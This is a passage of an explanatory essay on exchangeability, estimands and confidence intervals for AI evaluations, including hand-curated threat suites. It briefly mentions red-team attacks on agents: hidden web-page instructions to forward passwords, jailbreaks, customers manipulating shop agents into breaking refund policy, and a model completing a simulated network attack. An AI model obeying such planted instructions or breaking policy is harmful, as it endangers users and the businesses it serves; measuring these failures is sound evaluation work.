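# When evaluation tasks can stand for a population, and how to report hand-curated threat suites

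## What exchangeability means for evaluation tasks

An AI evaluation records how a system performs on a set of test cases. Developers, regulators and customers then tend to read the result as evidence about cases that nobody ran. That inference requires a condition statisticians call exchangeability, and whether it holds depends on how the evaluators chose the test cases.

If an AI agent that does office work fails 20 of 100 tasks, the result might support the claim that it fails about one time in five on those tasks. That claim requires only correct scoring and enough repeated attempts. The result might also support the much broader claim that the agent will fail about one time in five on all the work its users give it. The second claim also requires some link between the 100 tasks and the users' work, which the 20% failure rate doesn't provide.

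### Tasks, runs and populations

A *task* is one test case together with its environment and scoring rule. For example, a task might consist of an instruction to answer a customer's complaint, a mailbox, and a rule that counts any disclosure of another customer's data as a failure. A *run* is one attempt by the system at one task. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. A *suite* is the set of tasks in an evaluation.

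*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks by writing the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the average score the system would get over endless runs of that question and εᵢ is the chance deviation of a single run. More runs average out εᵢ but don't reduce the spread of xᵢ across questions. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong scoring and success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, endless repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance in the average score. The remaining third comes from which questions the suite happens to contain.

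*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) defines a system's overall accuracy as the probability that one answer to a single query is acceptable, averaged over a distribution of queries. This average is undefined until someone specifies the *target population*, which is the full set of tasks a claim is about and how often each one occurs. For the office agent, it might be every request that users send over the coming year, each counted as often as it arrives. It might instead be the requests of a single hospital, where the same agent could have a very different failure rate.

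Evaluators can't draw tasks from next year's requests, so they draw from a *sampling frame*, the list or stream they have, such as the usage logs for March. A frame usually misses part of the population, such as requests from customers who switched logging off or future uses of a feature due in June.

### Exchangeability, independence and random sampling

Let Xᵢ be 1 if the system fails task i and 0 if it does not. The outcomes are *exchangeable* if their joint probability stays the same when someone relabels the tasks in any order. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the condition as

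p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

for every permutation π of the labels. With three tasks and one failure, the failure is as probable in first place as in second or third. The labels carry no information, and only the number of failures matters.

Tasks can differ enormously in difficulty and still be exchangeable for an analyst who cannot tell from the labels which ones are hard. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes a 1972 dispute in which the statistician Oscar Kempthorne doubted that anyone could realistically treat schools as exchangeable, since the records showed that schools differ widely. His objection applies to tasks when records distinguish them, and the analyst should then use those records.

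Independence is a stronger condition than exchangeability. For example, if balls are drawn one at a time without replacement from an urn with two red and eight white, the draws are exchangeable but not independent. They are exchangeable because the order of the colors doesn't change the probability. The chance of red then white is 2/10 × 8/9 = 16/90, and the chance of white then red is 8/10 × 2/9 = 16/90. They are not independent because drawing a red ball first lowers the chance that the second is red from 2/10 to 1/9. The same is true of tasks drawn at random without replacement from a finite log, where failures correspond to red balls.

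In that example everyone knows what the urn contains. If the urn is large and nobody knows how many balls are red, drawing a red ball normally makes another red more probable rather than less, because it suggests that the urn holds many red balls. Evaluations rely on this kind of dependence. If the analyst treated the outcomes as independent, the first 100 results would not change the forecast for task 101.

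Exchangeability is a property of the probabilities that an analyst assigns to outcomes. Random sampling is a procedure that gives the analyst one good reason to assume exchangeability. An analyst can also assume it for tasks that were not randomly drawn, but then needs another reason.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what follows from exchangeability. For outcomes that are either failure or success, and a sequence that could go on without end, the theorem states that

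P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ

where k is the number of failures among the n tasks. In words: an analyst who regards the outcomes as exchangeable must reason as if there were a fixed failure rate θ, unknown to the analyst, and each task failed independently with probability θ. The rate θ is the share of failures in the long run. The distribution p(θ) expresses what the analyst believes about that share before any results come in.

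Suppose an analyst thinks the agent's failure rate θ is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. The first task then fails with probability 30%. If it does fail, the higher rate becomes five times as probable as the lower one, and the probability that the next task fails rises to about 43%. It rises because the first failure is evidence about θ, which applies to both tasks, and not because the first task affects the second.

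The theorem lets evaluators use results on tasks they have run to predict results on tasks they haven't, because both sets share the same failure rate. If 20 of 100 tasks failed and p(θ) is flat, meaning it favours no rate over another, the probability that the next task fails is 21/102, or about 20.6%. With a lot of data, the choice of p(θ) hardly matters, and the probability that a new task fails is close to the failure frequency so far.

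The theorem proves that some p(θ) exists but, as Bernardo stresses, doesn't identify it, so the analyst has to supply it. The formula can also fail for short sequences that have no continuation. For example, someone who has drawn all but one ball from an urn of known contents can name the last ball's colour with certainty, which no fixed rate between 0 and 1 would allow. The formula is a close approximation when the population is much larger than the suite, as it is in most evaluations.

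### Tasks that are interchangeable only within a category

An analyst often knows too much about the tasks to treat them all alike. Bernardo gives the example of a drug trial with several doses and with men and women from different ethnic groups. Few people would call all the responses exchangeable, but the assumption is often reasonable within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. This is called *partial exchangeability*. For evaluation tasks, it means that tasks are interchangeable within a category but not across categories.

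A suite's overall failure rate can differ from the rate expected in real work if the two have different mixes of tasks. Suppose the office agent's 100 tasks consist of 50 coding tasks with 18 failures and 50 email tasks with 2. If nine tenths of the real work is email and the rest is coding, and the tasks in each category are exchangeable with the real work in that category, the expected failure rate is 0.1 × 36% + 0.9 × 4%, or 7.2%. The suite's rate is 20% because it gives the two categories equal weight.

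The mix can even reverse a comparison. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1981) gives an example with 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. Among the treated patients, 50% recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. Yet treated men did worse than untreated men (60% against 70%), and treated women did worse than untreated women (20% against 30%). The treated group was three quarters male, and men recovered more often than women with or without treatment. For a new patient of unknown sex from a population that is half male, the estimated recovery rate is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it.

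Lindley and Novick then use the same numbers in a different example. The patients become plants, the treatment becomes a white variety against a black one, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes height. Variety now affects height, so a grower who plants the white variety also gets its usual share of tall plants and should use the overall figures, 50% against 40%. They conclude that a data set has no unique analysis until someone says what new unit the inference is for. Likewise, an evaluator can't get the population figure from a table of failures alone, because the table doesn't specify the target population or its relation to the suite.

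Bernardo adds a refinement for categories with few observations. The analyst may also treat the categories' underlying averages as exchangeable, like draws from a population of averages. Each category's estimate then moves toward the overall average, and the estimates based on the least data move the most.

### Exchangeable with each other, or with the population

So far we have assumed that the new task belongs to the same sequence as the old ones. Lindley and Novick define this condition separately. A set of n units is exchangeable if the joint probability of their outcomes stays the same under any permutation of the units. A further unit is exchangeable *with the set* if all n + 1 units together are exchangeable.

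Hand-picked tasks can be exchangeable with one another without being exchangeable with ordinary requests. Suppose a tester writes 100 tasks that she expects the agent to fail, then shuffles them. After the shuffle, a task's position gives no information about its outcome, so the 100 outcomes are exchangeable with one another. Suppose task 101 is an ordinary request from tomorrow's traffic, and the agent fails 20% of the tester's tasks and 1% of ordinary requests. The probability that task 1 fails and task 101 succeeds is 0.2 × 0.99, about 20%, while the probability of the reverse is 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal, but the first is nearly 25 times the second, so the ordinary request is not exchangeable with the tester's tasks.

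In the urn analogy, someone has looked into the urn, picked 100 balls with a preference for red ones, and put them in a bag. Shaking the bag makes draws from it exchangeable, but it doesn't bring the bag's mix of colors any closer to the urn's.

To support a claim about a population, a suite's tasks must be exchangeable with the population's tasks. Shuffling the suite makes its tasks exchangeable with each other, but that supports claims only about the suite. The two cases are easy to confuse because the usual formulas look the same in both. Miller derives standard errors, which measure how far an average might be off by chance, by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". This assumption makes the suite exchangeable with the super-population. For a hand-written suite, one can still imagine such a population, namely all the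 tasks the same people might have written under the same brief, but those are not the tasks that the agent's users will send.

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, explicitly include the unseen case in the assumption. They estimate quantities for which only synthetic data exist, such as survey answers that a language model made up, and they widen the estimate by the errors such data produced on earlier problems where real data were also available. (Their "tasks" are these estimation problems, not evaluation tasks.) They assume that the past problems and the current one are all exchangeable together, including the real data that nobody collected for the current problem. One of their examples uses 33 past problems from an earlier wave of a survey. If those 33 were exchangeable only among themselves, their errors would not bound the error for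 the new question.

### Where the assumption comes from

According to Lindley and Novick, an analyst who has taken a random sample from a population can assume complete exchangeability with it. Without a random sample, the analyst has to recognise which subpopulation a new case belongs to and defend that view. Lindley and Novick hold that exchangeability is a judgement by the person making the inference, not a property of the external world.

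That might seem to make random selection optional, and in a sense they agree. Discussing how to allocate treatments, they hold that a random mechanism is useful but not necessary, since a careful deliberate allocation could serve as well. One advantage of the random mechanism is that other people will believe in it too. This advantage also applies to selecting tasks, where it matters more than they allow. A developer who picks 100 tasks may sincerely think they are typical, but a regulator has no particular reason to agree, and drawing the tasks at random avoids that dispute.

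In Mouzouni's method for certifying AI systems, a person checks the system's top answer on a random batch of 50 to 100 items, and a calculation turns those checks into a reliability level with a formal guarantee. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the data distribution, but it requires the batch to be exchangeable with later queries. It would not hold for 50 queries that someone picked because they were interesting.

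Survey statisticians describe the same choice as one between design-based and model-based estimation, which *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem'* (2015) compares. Design-based estimation is justified by the sampling process. Model-based estimation adds an explicit model of the population, which in that paper is that the population is exchangeable in the quantities of interest, either as a whole or within identifiable groups. An evaluator who cannot say how tasks got into the suite cannot use design-based estimation, so the inference must rest entirely on the model.

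Data can help with only part of that argument. In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) treat judgements of similarity as more basic than probability, and they set out to separate the part of such judgements that can rest on data from the part that must rest on "pure faith". For a suite, the boundary is fairly clear. An analyst can compare results across months, authors or categories and discover that tasks in the suite do not belong together, but these comparisons cannot show whether tasks that nobody ran are similar to those in the suite. That judgement rests on knowledge of how the suite was put together.

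### Three ways to fill a suite

An evaluator draws a *random sample* from a frame by a chance mechanism. For example, the frame might be the March log of a million requests, from which the evaluator picks 100 with a random number generator. Each request has the same chance of entering the suite, 1 in 10,000, which is its inclusion probability. The 100 tasks are exchangeable with the other 999,900, so 20 failures among them support a claim about the whole March log. Extending that claim to the coming year is still a judgement, because the evaluator sampled only from March.

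With a *quota set*, the evaluator fixes the number of tasks in each category, perhaps 40 on email, 30 on scheduling and 30 on spreadsheets, and people write or find tasks to fill it. The shares can match real use exactly, but people still choose the tasks within each category and may favor requests that are short, clear or easy to score. A population claim from such a set requires the tasks in every category to be exchangeable with the real work in that category. Drawing them at random from that work would justify this assumption, but the tasks in a quota set are chosen by hand.

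A *curated threat suite* consists of adversarial or dangerous tasks that people wrote or selected because of the threat each one represents, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. The suite tests whether the agent withstands these threats, so it does not need to resemble ordinary traffic. Ordinary requests have no chance of being included, and nobody can state the inclusion probability of the threats that were. Here, 20 failures in 100 mean that the agent failed a fifth of the tasks its testers chose. Some of those tasks may never have occurred outside the test, because a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) invented them. Such tasks appear in no log, so an analyst could not weight them by how often they occur.

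## Stating the quantity to be estimated and computing its interval

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 40 tasks, ten times each, and the agent fails in 80 of the 400 runs, or 20%. The right error bar depends on the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, called the *estimand*. The evaluator should write it down before computing anything, because the same 400 results can give a narrow interval for one estimand and a wide interval for another.

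### Three possible estimands

The *fixed-suite rate* is the system's average failure probability over the tasks in the suite. The *population rate* is its average failure probability over the target population, with each task weighted by how often it occurs. The *worst case* is the highest failure probability of any task in a stated set.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates the two averages, using accuracy rather than failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making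 clear which they mean. The choice can change a conclusion, since two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy resembles the population rate, but the two can differ. NIST defines the wider set of questions by their similarity to the benchmark, so an evaluator can estimate generalized accuracy without naming a target population. The wider set is a super-population like Miller's. For a hand-written suite, it may not resemble the requests users send, so a claim about deployment needs a population defined by the deployment.

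Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, offers a way to choose between the fixed suite and the population as the target. The fixed suite is the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, as when someone reports a score on a published test or compares two models on the same problems. A repeat of that evaluation would use the same problems. The population is the right target when the problems stand in for tasks outside the suite.

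Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example with only two tasks. The first makes up 75% of the population, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The second makes up the other 25%, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. The population success rate is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

A suite that contains each task once has a fixed-suite success rate of 0.5, while weighting the tasks by how often they occur gives 0.35. Both figures are correct, and the corresponding failure rates are 50% and 65%. Running the suite a million times would measure the 0.5 very precisely but bring it no closer to 0.35, because the runs don't measure how often each task occurs.

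The worst case matters most when an attacker can choose the task, or when one failure is enough to do serious harm. The worst case within a suite is easy to overestimate. If all 40 tasks have a 20% failure probability and each is run ten times, there is a 74% chance that at least one task fails five or more times. An evaluator who reports the task with the most failures would then put the worst case at 50% or higher. Rerunning that task and counting only the new runs corrects this. For any wider set of tasks, the worst task in the suite gives only a lower limit, since a task that nobody ran may be worse.

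### Defining the estimand of an attack test

Security testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals in a test that they judged the attacker to have achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask what such a rate is an estimate of. Their running example is jailbreaking, which means rewording a harmful request or changing a model's settings so that the model complies. They argue that an attack success rate has a definite meaning only relative to a *probabilistic threat model* with three components:

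- a success criterion, which determines whether a given response to a given request counts as the undesirable behavior;
- a goal distribution, which assigns a probability to each harmful request an attacker might start from;
- conditions, which set out the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For the office agent, the criterion might be that the agent sends a password outside the company. The goal distribution might assign 60% of attacks to passwords, 30% to payments and 10% to personnel files. The conditions might let the attacker edit one web page that the agent will read, but not see the agent's instructions.

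The test only approximates this definition. A judge, often another language model, replaces the success criterion, and a list of prompts replaces the goal distribution. The attack success rate therefore estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under the threat model, which is the estimand. Hand-written suites often leave the goal distribution unstated. A plain average weights every listed goal equally, as the average of 0.5 does in the two-task example, whether or not attackers pursue the goals equally often.

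Chouldechova and colleagues liken the confusion this causes to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. No sample size would make that comparison meaningful. The same problem can arise when attack tests allow different numbers of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A rate that counts a goal as achieved if any of five attempts succeeds therefore has a different estimand from a single-attempt rate.

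Averaging success rates across tasks before computing other quantities from them can also change the result. In the two-task population above, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 67% for the first task and almost 100% for the second, for a weighted average of 75%. Computing this probability from the overall success rate of 35% gives 88% instead. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute such quantities for each task first and then average them.

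*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a published result that leaves the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that, among 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal in four cases. If that means four of the 328 prompts, the 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a deployment claim needs because users receive responses.

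### Deriving the interval

Once the estimand is fixed, the evaluator can work out how far the observed rate might be from it by chance. Let the suite have n tasks with K runs each. Let pᵢ be the system's failure probability on task i, and let p̂ᵢ be the share of the K runs in which it failed. If the runs are independent, p̂ᵢ varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The overall rate p̄ is the average of the p̂ᵢ, so for these particular tasks its variance is

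Var(p̄ | tasks) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K

This covers all the chance variation in an estimate of the fixed-suite rate. The choice of tasks adds none, because these tasks define the estimand.

For the population rate, the choice of tasks is a second source of chance. Assume that the evaluator drew the n tasks independently from the target population, and let τ² be the variance of the failure probabilities across that population. The average of n such probabilities has variance τ²/n. The law of total variance then gives the sum of the two parts:

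Var(p̄) = τ²/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

The first term is the between-task part and the second is the within-task part. Miller arrives at this formula, as do Milletarì and Kundu. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, as in the earlier example from Miller, but adding tasks reduces both.

If τ² is 0.04 in the earlier example of 40 tasks with ten runs each and a failure rate of 0.20, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.20 × 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.12. The within-task part of the variance is 0.12/400 = 0.0003. Its square root is 0.0173, so the 95% margin for the fixed-suite rate is 1.96 × 0.0173, or about 3.4 percentage points. The between-task part is 0.04/40 = 0.001, so the total variance for the population rate is 0.0013 and the margin is about 7.1 points.

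The margins for other numbers of runs follow in the same way:

| Runs of each of the 40 tasks | Margin for the fixed-suite rate | Margin for the population rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10.7 points | ±12.4 points |
| 10 | ±3.4 points | ±7.1 points |
| 100 | ±1.1 points | ±6.3 points |
| unlimited | 0 | ±6.2 points |

An evaluator who cares about the population should therefore use the budget for more tasks rather than repeated runs. In this example, 400 tasks with one run each require the same number of runs as 40 tasks with ten, and they reduce the population margin from 7.1 points to 3.9. To reach 3 points, the evaluator would need at least 171 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each. But new tasks usually take more work than new runs, because someone has to build an environment and a scoring rule for each one.

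Pooling the 400 runs of 40 tasks as if they were 400 separate tasks is a mistake. The usual formula for a proportion then gives a margin of 3.9 points, which is too wide for the fixed suite and barely half the width needed for the population. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues on repeated runs of coding problems, where the pooled interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones. Milletarì and Kundu show the error in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error for the population was 0.073, but the pooled one was 0.025. The pooled figure kept shrinking as they added runs, although the number of tasks never changed.

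Pooling misleads more when the tasks differ more. In Ye's extreme case, a system always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. The observed rate is exactly 50% each time the evaluation is repeated, so the fixed-suite rate has no sampling error, but the usual formula still gives a nonzero error.

### Estimating the two parts from data

In practice τ² is unknown, but an evaluator can compute the population interval without estimating it separately. The standard deviation of the n task-level rates p̂ᵢ, divided by √n, already includes both parts of the variance. In the example, the task-level rates would have a variance of about 0.052, of which 0.04 comes from differences between tasks and 0.012 from running each task only ten times. The standard error is √(0.052/40), or 3.6 points, as before. NIST finds that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly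 wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

The fixed-suite interval needs only the within-task part of the variance. The evaluator computes p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(K − 1) for each task, adds up the results and divides by n². This requires at least two runs of every task, because a single run gives no information about how much a task's outcome varies.

Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models that estimate a difficulty for every question. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, these regression models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. They also separate the two parts of the variance. A set of language models scored about 83% on average on two sections of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical fallacies. Their results varied less between runs of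 the same question for the tables than for the fallacies, but more between questions. Rerunning the same questions would therefore narrow a population interval less for the tables than for the fallacies.

Some evaluators try to remove run-to-run noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that low temperature. He considers a true-or-false test on which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one run per question was already 1/4, so lowering the temperature has not reduced it, and running the questions again can no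 longer reduce it either.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks can give a more precise estimate than measuring either system's own rate. Tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between tasks cancels when the evaluator subtracts the scores task by task. In one of Miller's examples, with no run-to-run noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' scores, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. The gain requires no extra runs, but it does require publishing the results for each task, or at least the standard error of the difference.

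### Many attempts at one task

When a suite has only one task, the formulas are simpler and the limits more obvious. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had completed an attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The natural estimate, p̂, of the model's success probability on that network is 30%. The usual 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/K), runs from about 2% to 58%.

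That interval is unreliable with so few attempts. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested it in simulations based on agents that operate phone apps. With three runs of a task, the interval contained the true success probability only 25% of the time instead of 95%. Most of the simulated tasks were nearly always or nearly never solved, and the formula gives an interval of zero width whenever all the runs agree. They recommend the Wilson interval, whose center and half-width are

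center = (p̂ + z²/2K) / (1 + z²/K)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/K) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/K + z²/4K²)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the center is 0.356 and the half-width 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has an 83% chance of at least one success at the estimated rate, and between about a 43% and 99% chance over the Wilson interval. The three completions also establish that the model can carry out the whole attack on that network, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the interval.

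More attempts at this network would narrow the range of 11% to 60%, but no number of them can yield an interval for networks in general. With one task, the between-task part is τ² itself, and a single network gives no estimate of how much success varies between networks. The next network might have a success rate close to zero or close to one, so the institute would need to attempt other networks before making a claim about them.

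### Tasks that come in families

Some suites fall between these two cases, with many tasks but few distinct ideas. Authors often write one scenario and produce variants by changing names, amounts or wording. A set of such variants, called a *task family*, breaks the assumption that the evaluator drew the tasks independently, because a system that fails one variant will probably fail the others.

Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Let sᵢ be the score on task i and s̄ the average score. The squared standard error becomes

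SE² (clustered) = SE² (unclustered) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks in the same family. If the scores within families are unrelated, the added term is close to zero. If they always agree, each family counts as a single observation.

The size of the correction varies by benchmark. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the unclustered one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same math questions in many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A ratio of 3.05 means the variance is about nine times as large, so the DROP questions provided about as much information as one ninth that number of independent questions would.

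An evaluator planning a suite can use a rule of thumb that Kaur takes from survey statistics. With m tasks in each family and a within-family correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a weak correlation increases the variance substantially when families are large. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents with 17 scenarios in which a dishonest customer tries to talk a shop's agent into breaking a policy, for example by having a refund sent to a new gift card. The researchers made eight more instances of each scenario by changing customers, orders and amounts, making 153 tasks in all. If all 153 tasks are treated as independent, a single agent's failure rate has a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points. The researchers also computed intervals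 with a *bootstrap*, which draws many artificial suites from the data, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. When they drew whole scenarios rather than single tasks, the margin grew to about 18 points.

The intervals are wider because the scenarios differ enormously. An episode counts as a failure if the agent takes a forbidden action or doesn't reach the permitted outcome. Averaged over six agents, the failure rate was 0% in two scenarios and above 90% in two others. Repeating a scenario with a different customer name therefore adds little information about how agents would do in a new scenario. The wider intervals also affect the paper's comparisons. Its attacks produced a failure rate 14.1 points higher than the strongest rival method's, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to +29.2, which just includes zero.

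D'Oro and colleagues made a different choice with similar data. Their benchmark has 15 phone apps, each with many scenarios, and each scenario has many configurations. Their bootstrap redraws the scenarios, configurations and runs but not the apps, because people picked them by hand and they aren't a random sample. In their simulations, redrawing only the runs gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

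The two procedures estimate different quantities. D'Oro and colleagues estimate performance on those 15 apps, including on scenarios in them that nobody wrote, and their interval does not account for variation between apps. The TACT-Bench interval accounts for variation between scenarios, assuming new ones would come from the same source as the first 17. Neither is wrong, but to interpret the interval, readers need to know which level the authors resampled.

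### Small suites and suites with no failures

The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, argues that intervals built this way work for benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually much too narrow for small, specialized ones. It sets the limit at a few hundred data points, well above the 40 tasks in the worked example. Student's t distribution, a standard adjustment, replaces 1.96 with 2.02 for 40 tasks and widens the population margin from 7.1 to 7.3 points. This allows for uncertainty in the estimated variance, but not for a very lopsided spread of results, such as 38 tasks that never fail and two that always do.

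The approximation breaks down completely when a suite has no failures. The estimated rate is zero, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. An exact calculation avoids this. If each of n independent tasks fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

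For 520 tasks, the size of the jailbreak benchmark AdvBench, this gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of tasks, gives 0.58%. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 0.9%.

Solving the equation for n instead gives the number of tasks that a system must pass to rule out a given failure rate. Kaur calculates these sample sizes, together with the chance that a suite of 520 tasks would show no failures even if the system had that rate:

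| Failure rate to rule out | Independent tasks needed, with no failures | Chance of no failures in 520 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tasks. A few hundred tasks are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But if even one failure in 10,000 uses is unacceptable, a system that fails at that rate is almost as likely as a safe one to pass 520 tasks without a failure. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 tasks, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

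Showing that a system has improved takes more data than bounding its failure rate. Suppose an old version failed on 0.1% of tasks and the developer believes that a new version fails half as often. By Kaur's calculation, 520 tasks without a failure are 0.77 times as probable under the old rate as under the new one, so a clean result is only weak evidence of improvement. It would take 4,602 tasks without a failure to shift the odds tenfold toward the new rate. A direct comparison of a system that fails 1% of the time with one that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 3,679 tasks per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

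All these figures assume independent tasks, so task families weaken them too. If the 520 tasks came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent tasks, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. This shortcut is approximate, so for the final figure Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. Repeated runs are a more extreme case. Ten clean runs of each of 52 tasks give 520 clean runs, but for a claim about the population they may be equivalent to little more than 52 tasks, for which the upper bound is 5.6%.

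Counting trials is even harder when a human tester adapts to the system. In Kaur's terms, a tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial would have to start from scratch with another tester, or at least with no memory of the first attempt.

### What the interval leaves out

Every population interval above assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks, or the families, at random from the target population. This assumption lets the formulas turn differences among the observed tasks into a margin of error for the others. None of the formulas contains a term for biased selection, such as a preference for tasks the evaluator expected the system to fail. Milletarì and Kundu call independent sampling a modeling assumption in their own formula and note that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

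A larger suite can make matters worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong rate. In the previous section's example, the agent fails the tester's tasks 20% of the time but ordinary requests only 1% of the time. With 40 tasks and ten runs of each, the population interval is about 13% to 27%. With 400 tasks of the same kind, it narrows to 18% to 22%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 1%. Weights can sometimes correct the estimate, but only if the evaluator knows how likely each task was to enter the suite.

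The interval also assumes that the scoring is correct. If a judge marks harmless responses as successful attacks, it raises the estimate in every run, and averaging doesn't remove the error. Confidence intervals measure only sampling variation, which Chouldechova and colleagues treat as a less serious problem for attack success rates than systematic errors like this one.

Selection can also hide failures. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a system fails on one type of input that makes up almost all of its real use and almost none of the test distribution. The system can then pass every test task, giving an upper bound on the failure rate well below 1%, even though it fails in nearly all real use. Only an assumption that links the test tasks to the real ones can rule this out.

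## How hand-curation breaks the assumption

When people pick tasks by hand, some tasks become more likely to enter the suite than others. If the system fails the favored tasks more often than the rest, the suite overstates the population's failure rate, and it understates the rate if the system fails them less often. Confidence intervals don't account for this error, but a short formula gives its size.

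### The size of the bias

We can write the target population as a list of N tasks, in which a request that users send five times appears five times. Each task j has a failure probability hⱼ, the chance that the system fails it in one run, and an inclusion probability πⱼ, the chance that the task enters the suite. The population rate h̄ is the average of the hⱼ, and π̄ is the average of the πⱼ. For a suite of n tasks, the πⱼ add up to n, so π̄ = n/N.

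Task j adds hⱼ to the suite's total with probability πⱼ, so the expected total is Σ πⱼhⱼ. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the expected suite rate:

expected suite rate = Σ πⱼhⱼ / Σ πⱼ

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N turns both sums into averages. Subtracting the population rate then leaves the bias:

bias = (average of πⱼhⱼ) / π̄ − h̄ = Cov(π, h) / π̄

Cov(π, h), the covariance of the two quantities, is the average of πⱼhⱼ minus π̄h̄. It is positive if the system fails more often on the tasks that are more likely to enter the suite, and negative if it fails less often on them. A simple random sample gives every task the same π, so the covariance is zero however much the failure probabilities vary. Hand-picking could also produce a covariance of zero, but an evaluator couldn't confirm that without knowing how the system does on tasks outside the suite.

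Only relative preferences affect the bias. If the evaluator doubles the suite by applying the same selection rule, every π doubles. The covariance and π̄ then double too, so their ratio stays the same.

Suppose an office agent receives 10,000 tasks in a month. Of these, 100 are adversarial, such as emails with hidden instructions, and the agent fails them 30% of the time. The other 9,900 are ordinary, and it fails them 0.1% of the time. The population rate is

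0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%

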